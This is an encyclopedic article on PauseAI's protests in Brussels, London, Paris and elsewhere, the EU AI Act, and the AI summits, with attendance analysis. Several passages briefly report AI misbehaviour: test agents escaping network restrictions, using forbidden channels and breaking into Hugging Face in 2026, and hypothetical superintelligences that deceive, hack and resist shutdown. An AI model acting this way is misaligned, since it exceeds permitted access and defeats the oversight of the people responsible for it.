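# PauseAI and grassroots AI safety protests in Brussels and other European capitals

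## PauseAI, the EU AI Act and the AI summits

PauseAI is a protest and advocacy movement that asks governments to halt the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems until people know how to make them safe and keep them under control. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. Its volunteers have demonstrated in Brussels, The Hague, London, Paris and cities on several other continents, mostly outside parliaments, company offices and international meetings. In Europe, their campaign has coincided with the making of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, and with a series of intergovernmental AI summits that began in England in November 2023.

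### The open letter and the founding

In March 2023 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but the leading laboratories carried on.

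Meindertsma had worried about AI since reading *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. That spring he put his job running a software firm, Ontola, on hold to start a campaign. PauseAI's *About Us* dates the group's first public action, a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, to the month of its founding. Meindertsma took the name from the open letter, and the institute that published the letter is now the movement's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026).

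PauseAI's proposed pause differs from the one the letter's signatories wanted. Meindertsma explained the difference to the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024). People could go on using existing models, and developers could go on building smaller ones, but work on the largest would stop until they could be made "provably safe". By that he meant a mathematical guarantee against, for instance, a system that pursues its own objective and resists being shut down. When Greenberg pressed him on whether anyone could build such a thing, Meindertsma conceded that he did not know how to build it, or even exactly how to define it. He defended the pause on the grounds that governments can always lift it, whereas nobody can undo the arrival of a machine more intelligent than its makers. This is a reasonable argument for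 a pause, but it does not settle when the pause should end.

In Brussels, "pause" can also refer to delaying the AI Act. Some companies have asked for more time before its rules apply to them, which is nearly the opposite of what PauseAI is asking for.

### Why the founders feared extinction

In 2023, Meindertsma told Euronews that there was "a real chance" of someone inventing a superintelligent machine within "the next couple of months" (Khatsenkova, 2023, *Could AI lead us to extinction?*). In this debate, a superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms people at almost every mental task.

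Barten and Meindertsma explained the reasoning behind the fear in a 2023 opinion article. (Otto Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about threats to human survival, and now sits on PauseAI's board.) They begin with an AI system that matches people across a broad range of mental work. Because that work includes AI research, the system could improve AI, and the improved AI could improve it further, which might eventually produce a superintelligence. The superintelligence would then pursue whatever goal it had. A malicious or careless person might have set that goal, or training might have distorted it. To achieve it, the system could hack computers, deceive people on a massive scale, or pay them.

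People have driven many animal species extinct as a side effect of growing food and building economies. Barten and Meindertsma expect a superintelligence with the wrong goal to treat people in much the same way, even if it doesn't hate them. The laboratories' answer is alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. The two men object that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, that people disagree about which values to use, and that engineers normally learn by trial and error, which won't work if the first failure leaves no chance to try again.

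The weakest step in their argument is probably the claim that greater intelligence guarantees victory. They compare humanity to an amateur playing the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The amateur cannot predict the moves but can predict the result. A reader replied beneath the article that he could easily beat a strong chess program if he first removed its queen. A cleverer opponent can lose from a bad enough starting position. Chess players can also judge Carlsen by thousands of past games, but there is no record of wars between people and machines. Another reader answered that an AI system would start with its own advantages in speed and knowledge, though neither reader could settle the matter by argument alone.

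Specialists also disagree about existential risk, the term campaigners use for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In 2023, several hundred researchers and executives, including the heads of leading American laboratories, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. But according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026), the second International AI Safety Report records that some of its roughly one hundred contributing experts find extinction plausible and others do not. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told the news agency AFP in September 2026 that percentage estimates of doom were "absolutely unscientific", though he too wanted governments to regulate.

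The same AFP report, published by Prothom Alo as *Doomsday tech*, allows a check on Meindertsma's early predictions. He was wrong about the timing. More than three years after he spoke of months, Russell, who takes the danger very seriously, still said that fears of extinction did not concern current systems. Meindertsma's most concrete fear in 2023 has held up better. It was that AI would find zero-day vulnerabilities, security holes that a program's makers have not discovered. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's technology, operating outside human supervision, hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. The break-in supports his argument about hacking and weak oversight, but it fell far short of a threat to humanity's survival.

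### From a Discord server to a federation

PauseAI began as a server on the online chat platform Discord. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes describe weekly group calls and individual volunteers, most of them new to campaigning, who started groups in their own countries. Khatsenkova reported that the collective had nearly 300 members by mid-June 2023. According to PauseAI, its British chapter became a company on 28 December 2023. The French chapter held its first gathering in May 2024, according to La Tribune's *A Paris et dans le monde, les inquiets de l'intelligence artificielle appellent*.

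Da Rui and Fournes also explain how a local group starts in Germany. When someone in a city shows interest, a full-time volunteer plans a first event with that person, travels there and helps hand out flyers. The new group then joins a monthly call between groups, and the national chapter tries to make sure it survives if its leader leaves. In the early years, many groups depended on one or two people, and some folded when those people became busy or moved away. To train organisers, PauseAI held its first PauseCon, a conference for volunteers, in June 2025.

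In December 2025 Meindertsma handed leadership of PauseAI to Maxime Fournes, a French machine-learning engineer. Fournes had taken a sabbatical after the release of GPT-3.5, joined in November 2023 and built up the French chapter, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. Clémence Peyrot, a former campaign manager at an animal advocacy organisation, took over from him in France. Meindertsma stayed on as chair of the board.

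PauseAI changed its structure as well as its leader. Until then, about twenty people had shaped decisions, and a different mix of them attended each meeting. A small paid team now runs PauseAI Global, the central organisation, and senior volunteers advise it. The chapters form a federation. Each adopts a common charter, a code of conduct and a set of public positions, but otherwise largely runs its own affairs. The central team's main safeguard against a chapter that drifts into other causes or condones violence is that it can withdraw the chapter's licence to use the PauseAI name.

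By mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes counted more than fifteen national groups and around 200 volunteer applications a month. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, an October 2026 report published on an Argentine website that seems to reprint another outlet's work, gives the number of countries as 17. It also reports that weekly sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face break-in, then reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The two accounts are consistent, since 200 applications a month is roughly 50 a week, the implied rate before doubling. However, both appear to rest on PauseAI's own records, and signing up online is a much smaller commitment than joining a street protest.

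PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Holly Elmore, who has a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology, founded it and registered it in California in January 2024. PauseAI's website still lists her among the heads of national chapters, which helps explain why outsiders confuse the two, but da Rui and Fournes say her organisation has its own leadership and approach. The distinction mattered in April 2026, when reporters found that a young man arrested over an attempted firebombing of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted on PauseAI's Discord server. Both organisations condemned the attack, and Elmore told Goldman that the server was global and public, and separate from the channels her own group used for organising.

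### The AI Act and the four summits

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal regulated AI according to how it was used. It would ban a few uses, such as government social scoring, and impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models, the kind PauseAI worries about, during the negotiations.

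| Date | AI Act | AI summits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its negotiating position (14 June) | |
| November 2023 | | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom (1–2 November) |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a political agreement | |
| March–May 2024 | Parliament (13 March) and the Council of member states (21 May) hold their final votes | Seoul, South Korea (21–22 May) |
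| August 2024 | The law enters into force | |
| February 2025 | The bans begin to apply | Paris, France (10–11 February) |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | |
| February 2026 | | New Delhi, India (16–20 February) |
| July 2026 | The Omnibus, an amending law, postpones the high-risk duties | |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | |

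Since August 2025, companies that bring new general-purpose models to the European market have had to document them and publish a summary of their training material. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties. The Commission can now fine companies that fail to meet them, and in serious cases it can order a model off the market. The Omnibus postponed the separate duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

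PauseAI wants training to stop at a set level of capability, but no article of the AI Act fixes one. This gap explains why Fournes could tell La Tribune in 2024 that the Act was encouraging but insufficient. It also explains the movement's interest in summits. Meindertsma told Euronews in June 2023 that companies under competitive pressure would not stop just because they were asked, and that nations compete in the same way, so governments would have to meet and agree on a moratorium. He wanted the EU to lead. The British government had announced its own summit a week before his interview appeared.

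The summits have produced declarations and voluntary promises. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm, which Meindertsma considered a small first step towards the binding treaty he wanted. In Seoul, sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments. The French hosts gave more attention to investment, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing declaration. The word "safety" was in the title of the Bletchley summit but not in those of the French and Indian summits, which were called the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit. The United Nations has since opened its own dialogue on AI governance, with a first session in Geneva in July 2026, according to Clubic's *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, but it has not produced a treaty.

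### Grassroots groups, safety professionals and digital-rights groups

Grassroots groups such as PauseAI rely on volunteers and try to show politicians that ordinary people care. Professional AI safety organisations employ researchers and policy staff. They include the Center for AI Safety; the Future of Life Institute; ControlAI, which briefs politicians; and METR, a research institute in Berkeley that investigates whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm. METR has a kind of access to regulators that no protest group has. The Irish Times reported that the European Commission has hired METR, among other specialists, to help its regulators spot models that evade human oversight.

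Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI does not typically write policy, but PauseAI UK sent a memo to every member of the House of Commons before a debate on AI safety in December 2025 and drafted some of the speeches.

Digital-rights groups focus on harms that people already suffer, such as surveillance and discrimination by automated systems. European Digital Rights, a network based in Brussels, campaigned during the AI Act negotiations for a ban on facial recognition in public places. Many people in this camp distrust talk of extinction because, they argue, it distracts from present problems and flatters the companies by making their products look immensely powerful. When the extinction statement came out in 2023, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, mocked it as tech leaders overpromising their product.

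The division is less clear among people who join protests. In Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the British campaign Pull the Plug, said she sees "good points on both sides" and that campaigners need not choose between them. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the post by da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI.

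## The protests of 2023 to 2025

PauseAI held its first three demonstrations in London, San Francisco and Brussels, within five days of each other in May 2023. By the end of 2025, its volunteers had called protests in Europe on about a dozen more occasions, mostly just before or during an international meeting on AI. No known headcount for any of them exceeds about sixty people.

### Three cities in five days

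PauseAI has given two versions of which protest came first. The Brussels protest on 23 May 2023 is the first in PauseAI's account of its history and in Goldman's article in Fortune (2026). But PauseAI also kept a list of past protests, which includes one outside Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in London from 19 to 22 May and another outside OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May.

Local newspapers in London support the list. Jones's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI* describes how Joseph Miller and Alistair Stewart launched the first British protest outside DeepMind's headquarters in King's Cross. They set up a table and a PauseAI banner, and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* calls it a "two-man protest". According to Foot's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*, the Islington Tribune was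 the only news outlet to cover it.

The Brussels protest therefore came third, after protests by PauseAI supporters in Britain and the United States, and was the first in the European Union. It was probably also the first that Meindertsma and his Dutch volunteers organised themselves. PauseAI issued the press release in Dutch and English but not in French, the city's main language, which is consistent with the organisers being Dutch.

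PauseAI (2023) called volunteers to a Tuesday lunchtime protest at the Microsoft Innovation Center on Rue Montoyer, in Brussels' European quarter. It chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but its main demand was that governments, and the EU in particular, hold a summit on the dangers of AI. PauseAI wrote the announcement before the protest and did not add a headcount afterwards.

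The next day, people protested at University College London, where Sam Altman was speaking on an international tour. PauseAI included the protest in its list but noted that it was "not officially PauseAI".

### Following the summits

London had the most protests in the movement's first year. PauseAI's list for 2023 has fourteen entries, including six for London and one for Brussels.

On 8 June 2023, PauseAI volunteers were due to gather in Parliament Square from 4 to 6 pm to ask Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, to take the lead in pausing AI development (PauseAI, 2023). Sunak's government had announced the Bletchley summit the day before, so the protest could not have prompted it. Three weeks later, PauseAI called volunteers to the Office for AI, a government unit in Whitehall, to make the same request of Sunak.

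Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an Australian group that publicised PauseAI's events, reported protests at the Foreign Office on 13 and 18 July. The protesters called on the United Nations Security Council to pause the largest training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. Britain chaired the Council that month and had scheduled its first meeting on AI for 18 July. PauseAI had also planned a protest outside the UN in New York that day but cancelled it.

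A protest in The Hague followed on Friday 11 August. Campaign for AI Safety announced it as a one-hour event at Wijnhaven, in the city centre, starting at four o'clock. According to the organisers, participants made speeches, handed out flyers, talked to local residents and called on the Dutch government to prioritise reducing the risks of AI. The date had no obvious link to an outside event, and it fell during the Dutch parliament's summer recess, when politicians were less likely to be at work.

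PauseAI first attempted a coordinated international protest on Saturday 21 October 2023, eleven days before the Bletchley summit. With partner groups, it announced gatherings in seven cities in six countries: London, The Hague, Copenhagen, San Francisco, Boston, Ottawa and Melbourne. *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023) reported the day before that the group would meet in Parliament Square Gardens for its "biggest protest yet". Campaign for AI Safety later confirmed that the protests had taken place and mentioned speeches, but did not say how many people attended in any city.

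On 1 November, the first day of the summit, PauseAI campaigned at Bletchley Park. Its press release (PauseAI, 2023) called for a halt to dangerous AI development and asked the delegates to put safety before economic growth. Other groups also tried to reach the delegates and the public. Campaign for AI Safety was paying for a few billboards in London, and reported that ControlAI was running larger campaigns there.

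After Bletchley, more than six months passed between protests in Europe. The only protest PauseAI lists for the following winter was outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco on 12 February 2024.

The next summit was in Seoul, too far away for most volunteers, so they protested in their own countries on 13 May 2024, eight days before it opened. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reports protests in thirteen countries, including Germany, Norway and Brazil. PauseAI gives the same total and names the same six examples in the same order, so the two accounts are probably not independent.

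In London, the protesters stood on a side street outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* reproduces a Wired reporter's account of their rehearsal. Their first chant demanded safe AI and then asked when they wanted it. Nobody was sure of the answer, and someone suggested "Later?" They switched to demanding a pause, which they could more easily call for immediately.

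In November 2024 PauseAI called another London protest, for the 21st, under the slogan "Come back from San Francisco with a treaty". The San Francisco meeting was a modest gathering of the government institutes that test AI models, though PauseAI's announcement described it as the next AI safety summit. Its delegates had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

The Paris summit of February 2025 was a better opportunity for European volunteers, because it was close and the hosts had given safety little time. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* listed protests in eighteen places between 7 and 11 February, from Paris, Brussels and Berlin to Kinshasa and Melbourne. It asked the delegates to begin work on treaties and on international bodies that could enforce them. The list was only a plan, and it still lacked details for Zürich and Milan. PauseAI's later summary of the same protests includes Kenya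 as a new country, but none of the eighteen places listed is in Kenya.

For Paris, the French chapter, Pause IA, proposed a day of talks, a quieter event than a street protest. Its *Presentation Document* scheduled the talks for the weekend before the summit and invited experts, organisations and members of the public to discuss how to govern AI. The chapter had not yet settled on a date or an auditorium when it wrote the document.

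The London protest took place in Parliament Square on Sunday 9 February. Miller, who co-hosted it, told Jones that governments were racing ahead without the consent of society. The campaigners wanted leaders at the Paris summit to agree on a treaty, but the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not attend.

### Google DeepMind and ASML

On Monday 30 June 2025 PauseAI returned to King's Cross, where Miller and Stewart had set up their table two years earlier, this time with a specific complaint against Google. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the Seoul summit's voluntary promises. PauseAI (2025) accused it of breaking them with Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025.

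PauseAI based its case on what Google published and when. According to PauseAI, Google released the model without a safety report. About a month later, Google published a short "model card" describing the model, which included some results from its own tests but did not mention outside testing. It later added that external testers had been involved, but did not name them and would not tell Fortune whether they included any government. PauseAI asked Google to publish its test results on time and name the testers. These requests fell far short of a pause, since Google could have met them without stopping any work.

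The protesters held a mock trial of DeepMind outside its London offices. Ella Hughes, who organised the event, told Loubser that the company needed "a big reminder that people are paying attention". PauseAI had just held its first PauseCon, and one protester Loubser interviewed had flown in from Philadelphia. In September, individual hunger strikers sat outside the same offices as part of a separate campaign.

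PauseAI's last European protest of 2025 was in Amsterdam on 13 December. It targeted the Dutch government and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines able to print the most advanced AI chips. PauseAI wanted ASML to sell only to customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence and accept independent checks (PauseAI, 2025). Unlike PauseAI's demands before each summit, this one was specific to the country where the protest took place. The Dutch government can restrict ASML's exports, and no other European government has comparable power over the supply of AI chips.

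### How many people came

Most of the protests have no known headcount. In the table below, "none known" means that neither the organisers nor a reporter appears to have given a number.

| Date | Place | Occasion | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–22 May 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | Launch of the campaign | 2 (Loubser) |
| 23 May 2023 | Microsoft, Brussels | Launch of the campaign | None known |
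| 8 and 29 June 2023 | Parliament Square and Office for AI, London | Appeals to the British government | None known |
| 13 and 18 July 2023 | Foreign Office, London | UN Security Council meeting on AI | None known |
| 11 August 2023 | Wijnhaven, The Hague | None apparent | None known |
| 21 October 2023 | London, The Hague, Copenhagen and four cities outside Europe | Bletchley summit | None known |
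| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | Bletchley summit | None known |
| 13 May 2024 | London and twelve other countries | Seoul summit | About 20 in London (Wired, in Slashdot) |
| 21 November 2024 | London | San Francisco meeting | None known |
| 7–11 February 2025 | London, Paris, Brussels and other cities | Paris summit | About 20 in London (Jones); none known for Paris or Brussels |
| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | Release of Gemini 2.5 Pro | From a "few dozen" (Transformer) to about 60 |
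| 13 December 2025 | Amsterdam | ASML's role in making AI chips | About 25 (PauseAI) |

Nearly all the available attendance figures come from London. There are none for The Hague, Paris or Brussels, so we can't tell whether PauseAI's following in those cities changed. The lack of figures is a weak sign that the crowds were small, because organisers tend to publicise a good turnout. PauseAI promoted both the October 2023 protest and the DeepMind protest as its biggest yet, but doesn't appear to have given an attendance figure for either.

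Online registrations are a poor substitute for missing crowd counts. For the Parliament Square protest in February 2025, seven people had registered as going on William Baird and Joseph Miller's sign-up page, *International Paris AI Summit Protest*, and about twenty came. For the DeepMind protest, the PauseAI sign-up page now lists 129 people as having gone, more than twice the highest estimate of the crowd. That figure probably reflects registrations, since neither of the other accounts is likely to have missed half the protesters. Foot had reported three days beforehand that the organisers expected more than 100.

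The London figures do not show steady growth. Reporters counted about twenty people in May 2024 and about twenty again nine months later. The crowd at DeepMind was perhaps two or three times as large, but some of the increase must have come from the conference. A protest that draws volunteers from several countries is a fair measure of the movement's committed core, but a less reliable measure of how many Londoners would attend on an ordinary weekday.

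PauseAI's protests spread to new countries faster than they grew in size. It announced protests in six countries in October 2023, thirteen in May 2024 and sixteen in February 2025. If London's twenty protesters in May 2024 were typical for a country, about 260 people protested across the thirteen countries. This is a rough estimate. The total could be higher if some countries held several protests, or lower because London already had one of the more active groups and most of the others were newer.

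Gathering petition signatures was also difficult. In August 2023, Campaign for AI Safety reported that a British petition for a global moratorium had 38 signatures. By late October, after the international day of protest and just before the Bletchley summit, it had 48. The open letter of March 2023, by contrast, had more than 27,000 signatures by the time of the Brussels protest. PauseAI could not count on famous names to publicize its own appeals, and there is no record of the letter's signatories joining the street protests in any significant numbers.

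### Protests and the AI Act votes

The AI Act went through its most important stages during PauseAI's first year, but none of the group's protests appears to have been timed to a vote on it, judging by PauseAI's list of protests and its index of web pages.

The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023. PauseAI's protests closest to that date were in London on 8 June and in Melbourne on 16 June. The London protest appealed to Sunak, who had no vote on EU law, and the Melbourne protest was at a convention centre where Altman was speaking. Later that month, volunteers protested in London again, still addressing the British government.

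PauseAI lists no protests in December 2023, when negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached their political agreement on the AI Act, or in March 2024, when Parliament held its final vote. The listed protests closest to the December agreement were at Bletchley Park more than a month earlier and in San Francisco two months later.

The date or place of two other protests could suggest a connection to the AI Act, and the likelier candidate is the Brussels protest of May 2023. It took place in the European quarter, twelve days after the responsible parliamentary committees had approved their version of the Act and three weeks before the full Parliament voted on it. But in its press release, PauseAI called for a summit and wrote about AI legislation only in general terms, without naming the Act or asking members of Parliament to amend it.

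The protests of 13 May 2024 came eight days before the Council of member states gave the Act its final approval. By coincidence, the Council voted on the day the Seoul summit opened. PauseAI describes the protests as preparation for Seoul, and they also took place in countries outside the EU, such as Brazil and Australia, which suggests that they were not a response to the EU vote.

PauseAI timed its protests to coincide with summits because it wanted an international treaty. Summits also gave scattered groups a common date and demand, so twenty people in London could present themselves as part of a worldwide protest. Timing also made it harder for the movement to influence the EU's AI Act. The movement was about a month old when the European Parliament adopted its position on the law, and the negotiations that followed took place largely behind closed doors.

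PauseAI's records could omit a small local action, and volunteers may have written to politicians about the Act without demonstrating. But a young movement would have advertised a protest outside the European Parliament on the day of a vote, and none is recorded. Since PauseAI does not seem to have held street protests over the Act, the Act's lack of a capability limit cannot count as a defeat for that method, and PauseAI cannot credit its demonstrations for the rules on general-purpose models.

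## The protests of 2026 and how large they were

PauseAI's European protests grew considerably in 2026. About 100 people demonstrated in Brussels on 23 February, by the organisers' estimate. Five days later, about 300 marched through London, several times more than at any earlier PauseAI protest with a known headcount. Over the summer, a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents and a public resignation at Anthropic led many more people to volunteer for the movement. It organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin in September, then marches in Paris and London in November. Reporters' estimates are available only for the London marches. For the other protests, there are either organisers' figures or none.

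### Place du Luxembourg, Brussels

In February 2026, PauseAI volunteers gathered outside the European Parliament to ask the EU to open negotiations for a treaty. At its first Brussels protest, in May 2023, PauseAI had asked governments to hold a summit on the dangers of AI. Governments had since held four, the latest of which closed in New Delhi three days before the 2026 protest.

PauseAI called the demonstration for half past three on Monday 23 February, on Place du Luxembourg, the square in front of the Parliament. Its proposed treaty would stop the development of AI systems more advanced than existing ones until researchers could demonstrate progress in making them safe. PauseAI also wanted international oversight before companies built larger systems, including monitoring of their computing power, compulsory safety tests and limits that no developer may cross. The police had authorised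 the hour-long event. The organisers planned speeches, mainly in English, around a large black box representing AI systems that nobody can see into or control.

The demonstration closed the second PauseCon. Didier Coeurnelle, a volunteer who had attended the first one in London, initiated and funded it, according to PauseAI UK. Participants spent the weekend in workshops, including one on making placards. On Monday they went to a conference inside the Parliament, then joined the protest.

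Around 100 people took part in the Brussels protest, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. There is no known police or press count. If the figure is right, this was PauseAI's largest protest up to then, as the organisers had promised on an early registration page, *PauseCon Brussels 2025*, which advertised "our biggest ever protest". The London march was larger still and took place within a week.

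Much of the Brussels crowd probably came from the conference. About 60 volunteers attended the first PauseCon in June 2025, and the protest outside Google DeepMind that followed drew at most about 60 people, so all of those protesters could have been conference participants. In Brussels the organisers also invited people who had not attended the conference, but nobody appears to have recorded how many came. The figure of 100 is therefore better evidence of how many activists PauseAI could bring to Brussels from elsewhere than of its support among residents.

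### Past the AI companies' offices in London

The London march began at noon on Saturday 28 February outside OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road. The marchers walked past the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google around King's Cross, briefly stopping traffic on a main road. They finished at St George the Martyr Church in Queen Square, where the organisers offered hot food and a discussion. The sign-up form, *March Against The Machines*, advertised the event as the first AI march in the UK. PauseAI UK organised the march with other grassroots groups, including Pull the Plug, a new campaign concerned mainly with harms from existing AI products.

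On its event page, PauseAI demanded that the head of every AI company publicly support a pause "in principle". Each would promise to pause if all the others did so at the same time and independent auditors checked that companies and countries were honouring a treaty. A company could make that promise without interrupting its work, so this was a much smaller request than the one PauseAI had made to the EU on Monday.

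People joined the march for different reasons. Transformer's reporter met a musician who wanted to license AI for legitimate uses only, three picture-book makers who feared that AI would replace them, and many people who complained about data centres and their water use. One speaker, the King's College London lecturer Rachael Kent, had won a class action against Apple over its App Store pricing and hardly mentioned AI. Some marchers shared PauseAI's main fear. A man with a master's degree in computational intelligence, who doubted that current models were capable of catastrophe, told the reporter that he "wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity". But many in the crowd might not have chosen PauseAI's treaty as their main demand.

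Published estimates of the crowd differ widely. MIT Technology Review reported "a couple of hundred" protesters. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak, and PauseAI (2026) announced "more than 300" on the day. Pull the Plug put the total at 500 over the whole day, including the discussion at the church. A media volunteer for the climate group Extinction Rebellion UK wrote in its *March Against the Machines* (2026) that she had marched with thousands of people.

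The figures of 300 and 500 could both be right, because they measure different things. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told an online commenter that his group's headcounts usually reflect the most people present at one time, which leaves out anyone who had already left or not yet arrived. He also said the march had become too large for anyone to see all of it at once, and called the figure of 300 "highly uncertain". The claim of thousands is not credible, because both main organisers had good reason to make the march look big and neither claimed more than 500.

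PauseAI UK reported that it and Pull the Plug had equal numbers in the crowd, which would give each about 150 people. Miller thought this was a slight underestimate for PauseAI, because more people had signed up through its page and many supported both groups. Even 150 would be more than twice the highest estimate for the DeepMind protest eight months earlier. The turnout also exceeded PauseAI's public forecast, made earlier that week, of over 100 people.

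In the press release, Miller said that every protest the group held was bigger than the last, but he later acknowledged that the London protest of February 2025 had been smaller. He said he had been busy and had put far less work into it than into others, and that in his experience attendance always depends heavily on the work that goes into organising. In early 2025 Miller largely ran the British chapter alone. A year later he had a deputy and several committed volunteers, which might have increased turnout even if the public was no more worried about AI.

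### Why volunteers signed up in the autumn

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around restrictions on their network access, communicated through channels they were not supposed to use, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own. Yeni Şafak adds that OpenAI later described the incident as a warning about increasingly capable agents. In September, Coxon left Anthropic, warning that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

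PauseAI had spent three years warning about AI systems that did not yet exist. The break-in gave its volunteers a recent example of AI agents escaping their developer's control, and Coxon, who had worked at one of the leading laboratories, had also given a warning. Both made the movement's argument easier to explain to strangers. Miller told a newspaper, in a feature that Formosa Deportiva seems to have reprinted, that handing out flyers at Brixton tube station in London had never been so easy, and that someone came up to talk every few minutes.

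Fournes directly linked the two events to the rise in weekly sign-ups, which reached about 100 and then 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. Sign-ups rose fourfold in August and September, according to the same feature. If that is an average for both months, and the starting rate was about 50 a week, PauseAI gained roughly 1,800 volunteers over the period, more than a third of them in the week of the warning. Much of the growth would then have come from a short burst of interest after one piece of news.

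The timing makes Fournes's explanation plausible, but PauseAI organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin during the week of the 681 sign-ups, and these could have attracted volunteers too. People also had worries that neither event had caused. Those who approached Miller in Brixton were concerned about children's thinking skills declining at school and about sloppy work in offices. He heard fears of AI "killing everyone" more often from young people.

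No headcounts are known for the September protests, so we cannot tell whether attendance also reached a record in the record week for sign-ups. The 681 people were spread across a federation with groups in 17 countries, an average of 40 per country. Many volunteers never become regular protesters. Before the autumn surge, Miller estimated that PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who did more than three hours of work a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up to an event or activity when asked. Someone who had just signed up might join either group, but would more probably join neither.

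PauseAI also held its third PauseCon in London that month, from 5 to 7 September. PauseAI's *PauseCon London 2026* lists 107 attendees, compared with about 60 at the first. The real number may be lower, since PauseAI's sign-up page for the DeepMind protest listed more than twice as many people as anyone counted there. Applications closed on 21 August, before Coxon resigned, so few if any attendees can have applied because of him. The published programme had workshops, canvassing and a panel of British politicians but no protest, unlike the conferences in 2025 and in Brussels.

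### From the American embassy to the Chinese embassy in Paris

The French chapter, Pause IA, organised a march in Paris on Saturday 14 November with Stop The AI Race, a movement that the documentary maker Michaël Trazzi founded in San Francisco. The two groups chose the date because Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet the following week at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen, China. The marchers wanted the two presidents to negotiate a treaty to stop the race to build ever more powerful AI.

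The route of the Paris march reflected its demand for a treaty on AI. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* lists a gathering near the American embassy at eleven o'clock, a march along the Seine to a second rally near the Chinese embassy, and a finish at the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Clubic reported that volunteers in Marseille planned to hand out leaflets outside the American consulate on the same day.

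Clémence Peyrot, the executive director of Pause IA, told the news agency AFP that about 100 people marched in Paris. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports this figure and a crowd of about 150 in San Francisco. It also reports that Stop The AI Race organised simultaneous gatherings in some twenty cities, including Berlin. There is no known headcount for Berlin.

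Pause IA presented the event as the first march of its size in France, which suggests that its earlier French protests, including those in spring 2026, were smaller or stayed in one place. No headcounts are known for the spring protests. The November turnout of a hundred people is respectable for PauseAI, but without earlier figures for Paris, it is hard to tell whether the autumn recruitment produced rapid growth or very little.

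The AI march was a tiny part of that day's protests in Paris. Students, trade unions and other groups were demonstrating over the cost of living, wages, violence against children and a bill on police use of firearms. The interior ministry counted 24,000 people in the capital, according to LB.ua's *У Франції понад 100 тисяч людей вийшли на протести* (2026), which cites Le Monde. That is 240 times the number on the AI march. A youth union claimed 200,000 people across France, almost half of them in Paris. Its Paris figure was about four times the ministry's, which shows how much organisers' figures can differ from official ones. There is no official figure to compare with Pause IA's estimate for the AI march.

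People did not have to choose between the AI march and the larger cost-of-living march in Paris that day. L'Internaute's *Manifestations du 14 novembre* (2026) lists the AI march as ending at one o'clock, an hour before the cost-of-living march was due to leave Place de la République, on the other side of central Paris. A climate movement had agreed to join the cost-of-living march.

### From the BBC to Downing Street

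A week later, on Saturday 21 November, hundreds of people marched from near the BBC's office in central London to Downing Street, according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). They called for tighter AI regulation and carried placards with messages such as "Just don't build AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that roughly matches people across mental tasks.

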